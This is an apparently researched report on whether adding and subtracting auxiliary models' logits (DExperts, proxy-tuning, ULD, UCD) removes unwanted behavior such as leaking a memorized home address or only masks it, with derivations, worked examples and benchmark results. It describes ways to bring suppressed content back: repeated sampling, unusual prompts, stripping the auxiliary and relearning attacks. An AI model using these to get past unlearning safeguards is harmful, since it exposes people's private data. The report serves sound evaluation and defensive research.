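# Does arithmetic on model outputs remove a behavior or only mask it?

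## What it means to remove a behavior or to mask it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Developers usually change this behavior by training the model further, which changes the weights. They can also leave the weights alone, run one or more other models alongside the large one, and add or subtract the models' numerical outputs at every step of the text. They use this output arithmetic to keep a model from producing abusive language or repeating private data, for example. Once the unwanted behavior stops appearing, it may have been removed or only masked. Telling the two apart requires being clear about what removal could mean for a language model.

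### From scores to text

A model works with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, though some systems always take the most probable token instead. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In the example, once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The model's earlier output becomes input just as the user's words do, so one unlikely draw can change everything after it.

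Before there are probabilities there are logits. A logit is the score that the network gives to one possible next token, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because a constant added to all of them cancels out. Lowering one logit by 1 divides that token's odds against every other token by about 2.7. If a developer subtracts 5 from the logit of "all" in the example, its probability falls from 0.44 to about 0.005, while "the" rises to 0.59, "your" to 0.27 and "that" to 0.14.

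Subtracting a finite amount from a token's logit never brings its probability to zero, and the probability it loses goes to other tokens. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that methods that train a model to forget have the same property, because softmax can only displace probability, and some of it ends up on paraphrases of the suppressed content. A developer can bring a token's probability to zero by banning it outright, but banning a street's name also blocks every innocent mention of that street.

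### One case, two models

Suppose a company runs an assistant whose training text included a few web pages with a private citizen's home address. When a user types her name and "lives at", the assistant completes the sentence with her address. Models do reproduce personal details this way, and Shankar and colleagues note that this happens especially with details that are rare or repeated in the training text.

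The assistant is the base model, the large model whose behavior the company wants to change without changing its weights. The company trains a small second model on the offending pages until it also readily produces the address. Any such additional model is called an auxiliary model. This one is an anti-expert, because it shows the unwanted behavior and the company subtracts its outputs. An auxiliary model that shows the wanted behavior, and whose outputs are added, is an expert. At each step the program runs both models on the same text and subtracts a multiple of the anti-expert's logits from the base model's logits before applying softmax. (The exact formulas are in the next section.) The street name has a high logit in both models, so the subtraction lowers its combined logit and some other continuation scores higher. The user interacts with the two models and the arithmetic as one combined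 system, which does not give out the address.

Every weight in the base model has the value it had before.

### What removal would be

In a database, the company could delete the row that holds the address, but a model has no such row. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model's weights. A developer can, however, delete the example from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Machine unlearning, the field that tries to undo the effect of chosen training data, bases its definitions on this kind of retraining. The forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The retrained model is what a developer would get by training from scratch without the forget set. If A is the training procedure,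 D is all the data and D_f is the forget set, an unlearning method should turn the original model, A(D), into something close to the retrained model, A(D \ D_f).

Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", but Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because a retrained model may still show the behavior. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce images that resemble him, since generative models generalize beyond their training examples. A workable definition is therefore that a behavior has been removed if it is no easier to bring back than in a model that never learned it, even if it still sometimes occurs.

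That comparison is clear for the home address because the forget set is a handful of pages. It is less clear for rudeness or skill at writing malicious code, because a model learns these from patterns across many documents. Bogen and colleagues hold that removal, which works on discrete pieces of data before training, cannot target such patterns at all. A model that never learned to be rude is partly hypothetical, so an experimenter has to use a stand-in, such as a model trained on filtered text.

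Masking hides the behavior but leaves whatever produces it in place. Bogen and colleagues call the attempt to control a model's outputs suppression, and they treat it as a fundamentally different goal from removal. The two are easy to confuse because they can look the same from outside, and some formal definitions don't distinguish them. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define unlearning as the search for an output distribution as close as possible to the retrained model's, with no reference to weights. A combined system that matched the retrained model's probabilities on every input would satisfy this definition perfectly, even though the base model inside it could still produce the address on request. Ren and colleagues recognize this gap and sort methods by whether the developers intend removal or suppression. They classify subtracting an auxiliary model's logits as suppression.

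*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between removing knowledge and obfuscating it. A developer obfuscates by injecting wrong or irrelevant information to cover the right information, which adds knowledge to the model instead of removing any. The paper applies the term to a kind of training, but the description fits an anti-expert almost literally, because the company began with one model that could produce the address and now has two.

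### The packed glass

Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades in their work on dispositions. A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if no one ever strikes it. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

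Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, argued against the equivalence with the example of a glass cup protected by a packing company. When a glass cup breaks, a few bonds give way first, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way at once and it shatters. Packing inside the cup can prevent the deformation, so the cup would survive a blow. But Johnston writes that "the cup is still fragile". The packing is not part of the cup, and it masks the cup's fragility.

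*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) describes the same structure using antidotes. A person who has first taken an antidote can swallow a fatal poison and live, because the antidote changes how the body responds while the poison stays chemically the same. Bird explains that a disposition shows itself through the object's underlying properties together with surrounding conditions that let those properties take effect. An antidote interferes only with the conditions. In a language model, the underlying properties are the weights, and the conditions include whatever happens between the logits and the output text. Subtracting an anti-expert's logits leaves the weights alone and changes what happens afterwards, so on Johnston's and Bird's accounts it masks the behavior.

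Choi and Gundersen reject this verdict about the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without its packing, which is a different disposition. One reply compares the packed glass with an unpacked duplicate that has the same inner structure. The duplicate is plainly fragile, so if dispositions depend only on a thing's inner makeup, the packed glass must be fragile too. That premise is questionable, because a key can lose its disposition to open a particular front door when somebody changes the lock, even though nothing inside the key has changed. Still, the argument suits language models better than glasses, because anyone who has a model's weights can make an exact copy and run it without the arithmetic on its outputs.

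Much of the dispute goes away once we specify which object we mean. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* distinguishes a glass from the larger object made up of the glass and its bubble wrap. The larger object is not disposed to break when dropped, but the glass is, and the wrap masks that disposition. Similarly, the combined system may have no tendency to reveal the address while the base model's tendency is as strong as ever. The combined system's tendency matters to a customer who can reach only the company's chat window, and the base model's matters to somebody who has obtained the weights.

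Turyn also allows for imperfect masks, which is useful for a system that draws its words at random. Bubble wrap that cuts the chance of breaking from 100% to 10% is a mask, even on the occasion when the glass breaks. Masks can also work by degrees. A lid keeps most of the heat in a cup of tea, and an anti-expert might suppress the house number but let the street through. Bubble wrap masks the fragility even of a glass that nobody ever drops, so a record of what happened cannot settle whether a mask is present. A clean log of past conversations has the same limit, so somebody has to change the conditions to find out.

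### Five tests

The mildest test condition is ordinary use. A tester gives the combined system the kinds of prompts its developers had in mind, takes one answer to each, and counts how often the unwanted behavior appears. Passing this test shows that the method works in ordinary use, but not whether it removed the behavior or masked it, since the behavior would be absent from the answers in either case.

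Repeated sampling gives the system the same prompt hundreds or thousands of times. If each answer reveals the address with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent answers reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, a single answer looks safe, but the chance that at least one of a thousand answers reveals the address is about 63%. The combined system should pass if it reveals the address no more often than the retrained model, which never learned it. The threshold is above zero because softmax gives even the retrained model a tiny chance of producing the right street and number. A pass applies only to the prompts the tester tried.

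Another test uses prompts unlike anything in the auxiliary models' training data. The tester might ask for the address in another language, inside a piece of computer code, or as an entry in a form. An anti-expert helps suppress the address only where it gives the address's tokens high scores, and training it on a few English web pages does not guarantee that it will do so for other kinds of input. A pass shows that the protection extends beyond the cases the developers prepared for, but the result applies only to the combined system and the inputs tested.

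The tester removes the auxiliary and runs what is left by itself. With plain output arithmetic, the base model will behave as it did before, because its weights never changed. The test is informative when developers claim to have moved the change into a model's weights. One way to try this is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher), here the combined system. If the student behaves well without the auxiliary, it passes the test. This shows that the new behavior no longer depends on outside help, but the old behavior may still be present in the student and easy to bring out.

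The relearning test checks whether a model has kept what it needs to produce an unwanted behavior. The tester trains the model briefly on the unwanted material, records how fast the behavior returns, and compares that with a model retrained from scratch without the material and then given the same brief training. If the tested model needs ten examples and the retrained one needs a thousand, the tested model had kept most of what it needed. Training on a single fact, such as an address, would teach it to any model, so a more informative test trains on neighboring material, such as other pages from the same website, and checks whether the address returns. Equal speed in both models is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of removal, but it covers only the kinds of training the tester tried. Shankar and colleagues argue that current evaluations can confirm that unlearning failed but cannot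 certify that it succeeded. The comparison also requires a retrained model, which nobody can afford to make for the largest models.

### Three levels

The survey by Shankar and colleagues, from July 2026, has a coarser scale with three levels. The lowest is behavioral suppression, where the model no longer gives the unwanted output under standard prompts, though the knowledge may persist in its weights. The next is representation-level attenuation, where traces remain in the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that produce the logits, but are weaker, and partial recovery may be possible. The highest is true forgetting, where the model matches the retrained model internally as well as in its outputs. The survey also ranks the levels by the attacker each can withstand. Suppression withstands unsophisticated users who can only send prompts. Attenuation makes attacks harder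 for people who also know the model's design or how its developers treated it, and only true forgetting withstands someone with full access to the weights.

They put output arithmetic on the lowest level, along with the other methods that act only while the model runs. That placement follows from how the methods work, and it is hard to dispute for the base model. For the combined system, it doesn't show how reliably the behavior is suppressed, which a company choosing between systems would want to know. One system might leak the address on the twentieth attempt and another might hold through a million attempts in forty languages, but both sit on the lowest level as long as the base model's weights stay the same.

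Shankar and colleagues consider suppression, the lowest level, an adequate defense for copyrighted text, where the typical adversary only sends queries and looks for verbatim passages. They ask for at least attenuation for memorized personal data, and for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge. By their scale, an anti-expert could be enough to address a publisher's complaint, but not to protect a woman whose address the model has memorized.

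## How the outputs of several models are added and subtracted

The company in the home address example subtracted the outputs of a single anti-expert. Most methods run two auxiliary models and use the difference between them. For every token in the vocabulary, the program computes

new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

The steering strength α sets how far the difference moves the base model's scores. At α = 0 the auxiliary models have no effect. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) proposed this rule to keep abuse out of generated text. Later methods mostly keep the rule and change what the auxiliary models learn.

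The sum runs token by token, so the auxiliary models normally have to share the base model's vocabulary. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, also tried auxiliaries with other vocabularies, using a program that turns each auxiliary token back into text and looks for matching base tokens. The program needs the base model's logits but not its weights. Two auxiliaries with n parameters each add about 2n/N to the computation of a base model with N parameters, so two one-billion-parameter auxiliaries add about 20% to that of a ten-billion-parameter base model.

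### From a sum of logits to a product of probabilities

Let p_i be the base model's probability for token i, p_i⁺ the expert's and p_i⁻ the anti-expert's. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is the same for every token, so a logit is a log-probability plus a constant: z_i = log p_i + c. Substituting this into the rule for all three models gives

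new z_i = log p_i + α (log p_i⁺ − log p_i⁻) + C

where C = c + α (c⁺ − c⁻). C is also the same for every token, so it cancels in softmax. What remains is

new p_i ∝ p_i × (p_i⁺ / p_i⁻)^α

Dividing by the sum over the vocabulary makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The rule therefore multiplies each base probability by a ratio raised to the power α. Where the two auxiliaries give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and only the renormalization changes that token's probability. This is why a difference between two models works better than one model's raw scores. Two small models of the same kind have learned much the same grammar and make many of the same mistakes, and these cancel, leaving the effect of whatever differed in their training.

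### A worked example

Suppose only three tokens can come next: a secret, a wrong alternative and "unknown". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. An auxiliary model trained with the secret gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and one trained without it gives 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The second auxiliary model still gives the secret some probability, as it would any plausible guess.

At α = 1 the three products are 0.80 × (0.10/0.70) ≈ 0.114, 0.15 × (0.50/0.20) = 0.375 and 0.05 × (0.40/0.10) = 0.200. They add up to about 0.689, so the secret's new probability is 0.114/0.689, or about 16.6%. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

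| Steering strength α | Secret | Alternative | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 54.4% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.93% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 42.3% | 57.7% |

Each further unit of α divides the odds of the secret against the alternative by 7 × 2.5 = 17.5. It also multiplies the odds of "unknown" against the alternative by 1.6, and at α = 3 "unknown" becomes the most probable token, although it was the least probable under the base model. As α grows, the base model's probabilities matter less, and eventually the token with the largest ratio has nearly all the probability. This does no harm with three sensible tokens, but in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, the token with the largest ratio may well make no sense in the sentence.

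### A justification for adding logits

One could combine three models in other ways, for example by averaging their probabilities. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, give a reason to prefer sums of logits. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i)

which is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. They then look for the distribution q that is close to some models and far from others. For a base model, an expert and an anti-expert, that means making the following as small as possible:

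D(q‖p) + α D(q‖p⁺) − α D(q‖p⁻)

The weights 1, α and −α add up to 1, so the three sums merge into one:

Σ_i q_i log( q_i / [p_i (p_i⁺/p_i⁻)^α] ) = D(q‖new p) − log Z

Here Z renormalizes the product and does not depend on q. The divergence on the right has its minimum, zero, exactly when q equals the product form derived above. The paper's theorem also lets the weights differ from token to token.

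In this framework, an auxiliary need not be a separate network. To generate a fairy tale, Dekoninck and colleagues take a model's output when prompted to write for a child and subtract 0.6 times its output when prompted to write for an adult. Their theorem shows that the sum is the best compromise between three given models at the next token, by this measure of distance. It does not show that the compromise gives a secret the right probability, because that depends on what the auxiliaries have learned.

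### Choosing a fair contrast

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the base model and trained both auxiliaries on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters called toxic, and the expert from about 1.4 million that no rater called toxic. If the expert had instead learned from encyclopedia articles, the difference between the two auxiliaries would have pushed the base model away from the style of internet comments as well as from abuse. They chose α = 2.0 after weighing toxicity against fluency. For a second task, they trained one auxiliary on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. This pair could steer the base model toward positive text with α = 3.2 or toward negative text with α = −3.2.

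They also tried doing without a trained expert by letting the base model play that part. The rule becomes

new logit = (1 + α) × base logit − α × anti-expert logit

This still reduced toxicity but made the text less fluent and varied, which they attribute to a less effective contrast. In the three-token example, a poor contrast even makes the secret more likely. The base model gives the secret a probability of 0.80 and the anti-expert gives it only 0.70, so the ratio is above 1, and at α = 1 the secret's probability rises to about 0.87. An anti-expert used this way helps only where it gives the unwanted token a higher probability than the base model does.

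### Cutting off implausible tokens

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, had a different aim, which was to make long passages less repetitive and more coherent. They trained nothing. They took a large model and the smallest model of the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, and scored each token by

log p(large model) − log p(small model)

The reasoning is that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so text to which the small model assigns a much higher probability than the large model does probably reflects a fault of this kind. The large model is called the expert and the small one the amateur. In this report's terms, the large model is the base model and the amateur stands in for an anti-expert.

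Used alone, the score can rank nonsensical tokens too high and correct ones too low. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is nearly 40,000, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. After the letters "unic", both models correctly give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so its score is almost zero and worse continuations score higher.

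Li and colleagues solve both problems with a plausibility cutoff. A token is eligible only if the large model gives it at least a tenth of the probability that the model gives its top token. This excludes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it may leave "orn" as the only candidate. Li and colleagues write the cutoff as α = 0.1. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) cites the 0.1 as if it were a steering strength, but it only determines which tokens are eligible and does not multiply any difference between models.

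A cutoff of this kind can make it impossible to suppress text the base model has memorized. In a memorized address, as at the end of "unicorn", the base model gives nearly all the probability to one token. If that token has a probability of 0.95, every alternative has less than a tenth of that, so the cutoff excludes them all and no value of α can displace the memorized token. The original DExperts procedure carries the same risk because it applies the auxiliaries only to the most probable base tokens that together reach 90%. A memorized token can reach that threshold alone, which a toxic word seldom does.

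Suriyakumar and colleagues combine the models before truncating, and the order matters. In the three-token example at α = 2, the alternative and "unknown" together have 99% of the probability, so a 90% cutoff applied after the sum would exclude the secret. If the cutoff were instead applied before the sum, to a base model that gave the secret a probability of 0.95, it would exclude every token except the secret.

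### Borrowing a change from a smaller model

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which uses the general rule to make a large model behave as if it had been trained to follow instructions. Developers train a copy of a small model to follow instructions, subtract the original's logits from the copy's, and add the difference to the large model's logits. In the main experiments, the small models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 with and without chat training, and the large model was the 13- or 70-billion-parameter version without it. By default, the method doesn't scale the difference, which is equivalent to α = 1.

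The subtracted model is called an anti-expert in their paper too, but it has learned no unwanted behavior. It marks the starting point, so that the difference contains only what the training changed. The sum can also be regrouped as

small tuned logit + (large untuned logit − small untuned logit)

On this reading, the method starts with the small tuned model and adds what a larger model has learned from its scale. The transferred change can be very specific. When a small model was tuned on math problems whose solutions put four hash marks before the final answer, over 99.7% of the answers from the combined models did so too, even though the large model had no training on that format.

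Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to forgetting. They start with two identical copies of a small model, so the difference between their outputs is zero and the combined system behaves like the base model. They freeze one copy and train the other, computing the loss on the combined output of all three models. Gradient ascent, for instance, lowers the probability that the combined system gives to the answers in the forget set. The trained copy therefore learns a correction fitted to this base model and to the strength used in training, α = 1.

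Changing α afterwards worsens that fit. The paper tests several values of α on one question about Hina Ameen, an invented author who writes about geology. At α = 0.2 and 0.5 the combined system still answered "geology". At 1.0 it gave the fluent but false answer "mythology". At 2.0 the sentence no longer made sense, and at 5.0 it contained made-up words.

### A single model that only remembers

Gradient ascent has a weakness that comes from its loss. The loss on a correct token is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training can keep "improving" after the model has stopped producing sensible text. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, avoid this by turning the task around. Their method, called ULD (unlearning from logit difference), trains one assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts it:

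new logit = base logit − α × assistant logit

The assistant's training loss has two parts. One trains it to predict the correct next token on the forget set, and the other trains it to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability on the retain set. A model can reach both targets, so the loss cannot decrease without limit.

The flat output protects the rest of the base model's knowledge. If the assistant gives all tokens the same logit, subtraction lowers every base logit by the same amount, and softmax cancels that shift. In the paper's illustration, the assistant responds to a prompt about Isaac Newton by putting its probability on "physicist", so subtraction makes that token less likely. Its output for a prompt about Aristotle is flat, so the base model's answer doesn't change. In terms of the general rule, ULD's expert gives every token equal probability.

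Subtracting the assistant suppresses the secret more when the assistant has memorized the forget set more sharply. If the assistant in the three-token example gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, subtracting it at α = 1 lowers the secret's probability to about 48%. An assistant that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 lowers it to about 4%. Ji and colleagues sharpen the memory by adding paraphrases of the forget set. They also include wrong answers to the same questions in the data on which the assistant must stay flat, so that it doesn't just respond to the form of the question.

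They build the assistant from the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers and its output layer, and train fewer than 20 million added parameters. Their subtraction weights are 0.75 for invented authors and 0.5 for the Harry Potter books. Because the assistant reuses the base model's layers, it starts with some knowledge of ordinary language, and whatever survives training is also subtracted. To limit such errors, they use a plausibility filter set at 0.01. If the filter works like Li and colleagues' cutoff, a secret token to which the base model assigns more than about 99% probability would again be the only eligible token.

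### Training one auxiliary with the forget set and one without

The methods closest to the definition of unlearning try to reproduce the effect of retraining at a small scale. UCD (unlearning via contrastive decoding), by Suriyakumar and colleagues, starts with a small "clean" model that was not trained on the forget set. It trains one copy of this model on the forget set and another on the retain set. It then takes the base model's log-probabilities and subtracts α times the difference between the first copy's log-probabilities and the second's. This is the general rule with the terms in a different order.

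They also propose a one-sided form, UCS (unlearning via contrastive suppression), which lowers tokens but never raises them:

new log-probability = base log-probability − max(log-probability with the forget set − log-probability without it, 0)

followed by renormalization. The printed formula has no α, although the text below it mentions one. In the three-token example, the rule divides the secret's probability by 7 and leaves the other two as they were. The secret falls to 36.4%, compared with 16.6% under the two-sided rule at α = 1. The alternative stays three times as likely as "unknown", just as in the base model. The one-sided form therefore follows the base model more closely, which helps when the auxiliary trained without the forget set is a poor guide to everything else. It also has to use log-probabilities and not raw logits. The constants that cancel in the two-sided rule would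 otherwise shift the point at which the maximum takes effect.

A clean small model can be hard to find. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out a standard test on the Harry Potter books because they could not obtain a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained on the books. When no clean model exists, they substitute a model already treated with another unlearning method, and the one-sided form tended to work better then.

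Merchant and Levy use the same two-sided sum as their linear rule but choose the training data more carefully. For a test with news articles, they too train one auxiliary on the forget set alone and the other on the retain set. For a test with invented authors, the retain set is about nine times as large as the forget set, so auxiliaries trained on these two sets would differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. In that test, they instead train one auxiliary on all the data and the other on only the retain set, which reproduces on a smaller scale the difference between the original model and the retrained one.

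Their second rule uses ranks. It finds the k tokens on which the small models trained with and without the forget set diverge most, and sets those tokens' logits to minus infinity. This makes their probabilities exactly zero, which no finite subtraction can do. With k = 1, the secret in the three-token example disappears, and the alternative and "unknown" keep their old proportions, at 75% and 25%. Only the rank of the divergence matters, not its size, which helps when the small models identify the right tokens but diverge too little on them. But the rule blocks k tokens at every step, even on harmless prompts where the small models hardly differ, whereas the linear rule has little effect when they agree closely.

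### When the sum equals the retrained model

Subtracting two small models from a large one could in principle give exactly the output of retraining. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove this for two cases. Write P for the original large model and P* for the large model retrained without the forget set. Write A for the small model trained with the forget set and A* for the small one trained without it. The rule is

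log P_new = log P − α (log A − log A*)

In the first case the auxiliaries are the full-size models themselves, so A = P and A* = P*, and α = 1. Then

log P_new = log P − (log P − log P*) = log P*

and the combined system gives every token exactly the retrained model's probability. The researchers offer this only as a sanity check, since anyone who had P* could simply use it.

The second case allows small auxiliaries. Assume that for every token the small models' difference is m times the large models' difference, with the same positive number m throughout:

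log A − log A* = m (log P − log P*)

Now set α = 1/m. The rule gives

log P_new = log P − (1/m) × m (log P − log P*) = log P*

which is again the retrained model's output. The assumption can even be loosened a little. If the two sides differ by a constant that is the same for all tokens, softmax cancels it and the result still holds.

The method depends on the assumption that when a small model learns the forget set, its probabilities shift in the same pattern as a large model's and differ only in the size of the shift. Using a single α for all prompts also requires m to be the same for all prompts. But a large model might memorize a rare address from two web pages while a small one learns only the city, and then m would be near 1 for the city and near 0 for the house number.

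Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that strict proportionality is probably too strong an assumption, and consider a case where the ratio of the two differences varies between two positive bounds. If the ratio for a given token is r instead of m, a fraction 1 − αr of the original log-difference remains. For example, if the original model is 1,000 times as likely as the retrained one to produce a secret token, and r = 0.5 and α = 1, half of the log-difference remains. Before renormalization, the token is then still about 32 times as likely as under the retrained model.

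The combined system can still match the retrained model closely in practice. In one printed example, the models were asked to name a fictional author born in Baku in 1970. The original model gave the memorized name. The retrained model, which had never seen that name, made up "Leyla Qasimova", and so did the combined system under UCD. The one-sided form made up a different name.

### Why the best strength is often above 1

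If small models pick up a weaker version of the change, m is below 1 and the best α, 1/m, is above 1. Merchant and Levy's results with the invented authors fit this well. For their 8-billion-parameter base model, the best overall score came at α = 1.5 with 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and at α = 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter ones. Under the proportionality assumption, m is about 0.67 for the smaller auxiliaries and 0.83 for the larger ones, so the larger ones come closer to reproducing the full difference. Auxiliaries from other model families did best at α between 2.4 and 3.0. This is expected if their differences carry over less well, although the imperfect matching of vocabularies may also have contributed.

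On the news test, the best strengths for questions about the articles were 0.8 with 1.3-billion-parameter auxiliaries and 1.0 with 2.7-billion-parameter ones. One likely reason is that the auxiliary in that test learned from the forget set alone, which may exaggerate the difference and push m above 1. Yet on the same test, a strength of about 1.5 best avoided both too much and too little forgetting. If the proportionality held exactly, one value of α would reproduce the retrained model and so be best by every measure of closeness to it. The best strength differed between measures, which suggests that proportionality is only a rough approximation on this test.

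Suriyakumar and colleagues found best values of 0.5 and 1.0, but tried nothing above 1.0. Their auxiliaries were about half the size of the base model, so m may have been closer to 1. The values from detoxification are little help in estimating m, because the developers who chose α = 2.0 wanted to reduce abuse as much as they could while keeping the text fluent, and had no retrained model to match.

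In the three-token example, the right strength depends on m. If m = 1, the retrained model would give the secret a probability of 16.6%, and α = 2 would suppress it far too much. If m = 0.5, the retrained model would give it 0.93%, and α = 1 would leave it about 18 times too likely. The three models alone are not enough to determine m. Researchers can tune α on a benchmark because they have a retrained model for comparison, but a company that uses output arithmetic to avoid retraining does not.

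### Why equal outputs do not mean equal weights

Both proofs concern probabilities. Suriyakumar and colleagues stress that their method computes no new model and learns no new weights. A strong definition of unlearning, which requires the updated weights to match those from retraining, therefore does not apply. They leave open what should count as meaningful unlearning instead, and warn against presenting the method as permanent deletion.

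Two ordinary networks can have the same outputs but different weights. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, together with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing any output. That difference is harmless, but the difference between a combined system and a retrained model is more serious because the combined system still contains the unchanged base model. At α = 2 in the three-token example, the combined system gives the secret a probability of less than 1%, while the base model inside it still gives it 80%. Further training changes the weights, so it can affect the combined system and the retrained model differently even if their outputs match on every prompt.

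## Results on the kind of inputs the method was built for

The mildest of the five tests uses ordinary prompts of the kind the developers had in mind. Researchers have mostly run it on three public benchmarks.

### What the benchmarks measure

RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) is a collection of sentence openings from web pages. A model continues each opening, and a classifier, Perspective API, scores the continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. To test DExperts, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 harmless openings, because a user might encounter abuse without provoking it. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening and recorded the highest toxicity score among them, which they averaged over all openings. They also recorded the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. The test involves no retrained model, so a lower result on either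 measure always counts as better.

The invented authors mentioned earlier come from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which has 200 of them, each with 20 questions and answers. No model starts with information about these authors, so experimenters first train one on all 200 and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Producing a retrained model takes little compute here, because it only requires training a fresh copy of the starting model on the authors to be kept.

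The original TOFU scores are forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each question about a forgotten author, experimenters compute a ratio comparing the probability of the correct answer with those of several wrong ones. The test compares the distribution of these ratios in the treated model with the distribution in the retrained one, and the two models count as indistinguishable if the p-value is above 0.05. This standard is lenient for small forget sets, where the test detects only large differences. Model utility combines scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts.

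*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines more measurements into an aggregate of three scores, for memorization, privacy and utility. The memorization score, despite its name, rises as the model reproduces less of the forget set. The privacy score is high when an outsider can't tell that the model trained on the forgotten material. The utility score includes a check that answers about forgotten authors are still fluent. The aggregate is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it stays low if any one of them is low.

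Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *MUSE* benchmark from BBC articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. To test verbatim memory, they give the model the start of a passage it was meant to forget and score how much its continuation overlaps with the original, from 0 to 100. They also ask questions about the texts it was meant to forget and those it was meant to retain, such as what position the politician Stuart McDonald was appointed to, and score the answers in the same way.

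MUSE also has a privacy score, based on an attack that looks at the least likely words of a text. These tend to be less surprising to a model that has trained on the text. Lee and colleagues measure how well this separates forgotten articles from similar ones the model never saw, using the area under the curve (AUC), for which 0.5 means guessing. They then compute

privacy leakage = 100 × (treated AUC − retrained AUC) / retrained AUC

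A score near −100 means that the model is still familiar with the articles it was meant to forget. A score of zero matches the retrained model, and a large positive score means that those articles are less familiar to the model than articles it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5.

In both TOFU and MUSE, the base model learns the forget set in a short final round of training, and the auxiliary models usually learn it in a similar round. This favors output arithmetic, because a small model can easily go through the same change. An address that a model learned from two web pages in the middle of its main training is probably a harder case, and neither benchmark includes such a case.

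### Toxicity and instruction following

Untreated GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the harmless openings. Using DExperts with auxiliaries of the same size, Liu and colleagues reduced this to 12.8%. The toxicity score of the worst continuation for each opening fell from 0.53 to 0.31 on average. The text became somewhat less fluent, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts it, rose from 25.5 to 32.4.

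The non-toxic expert alone still produced something toxic for 46% of the openings. Subtracting the anti-expert without a trained expert lowered the figure to 19%, but perplexity doubled to 52 and the variety of three-token sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Most of the suppression therefore seems to come from the anti-expert, while the expert mainly limits the damage to the text. DExperts matched the strongest rival method even when its auxiliary models were trained on only about 650 comments, which took three minutes on one GPU.

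Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared single continuations of 120 openings and judged DExperts to be less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it to be more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. This is compatible with the larger difference because a single continuation of a harmless opening is seldom toxic, but the worst of 25 often is. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had no safety training, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

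Liu and colleagues judged proxy-tuning against a different standard, a large model that developers had tuned directly. They measured how much of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models the method closed. Averaged over five measures, it closed 91.1% at 13 billion parameters and 88.1% at 70 billion. Results varied widely across the measures. In a test where the prompts are hateful statements and the model should not add another, the 70-billion-parameter model's share of toxic answers fell from 67.4% to zero. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, about half way to the directly tuned model's 51.8%. On open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, proxy-tuning beat direct tuning by 85.1% to 79.6%, which raises the average.

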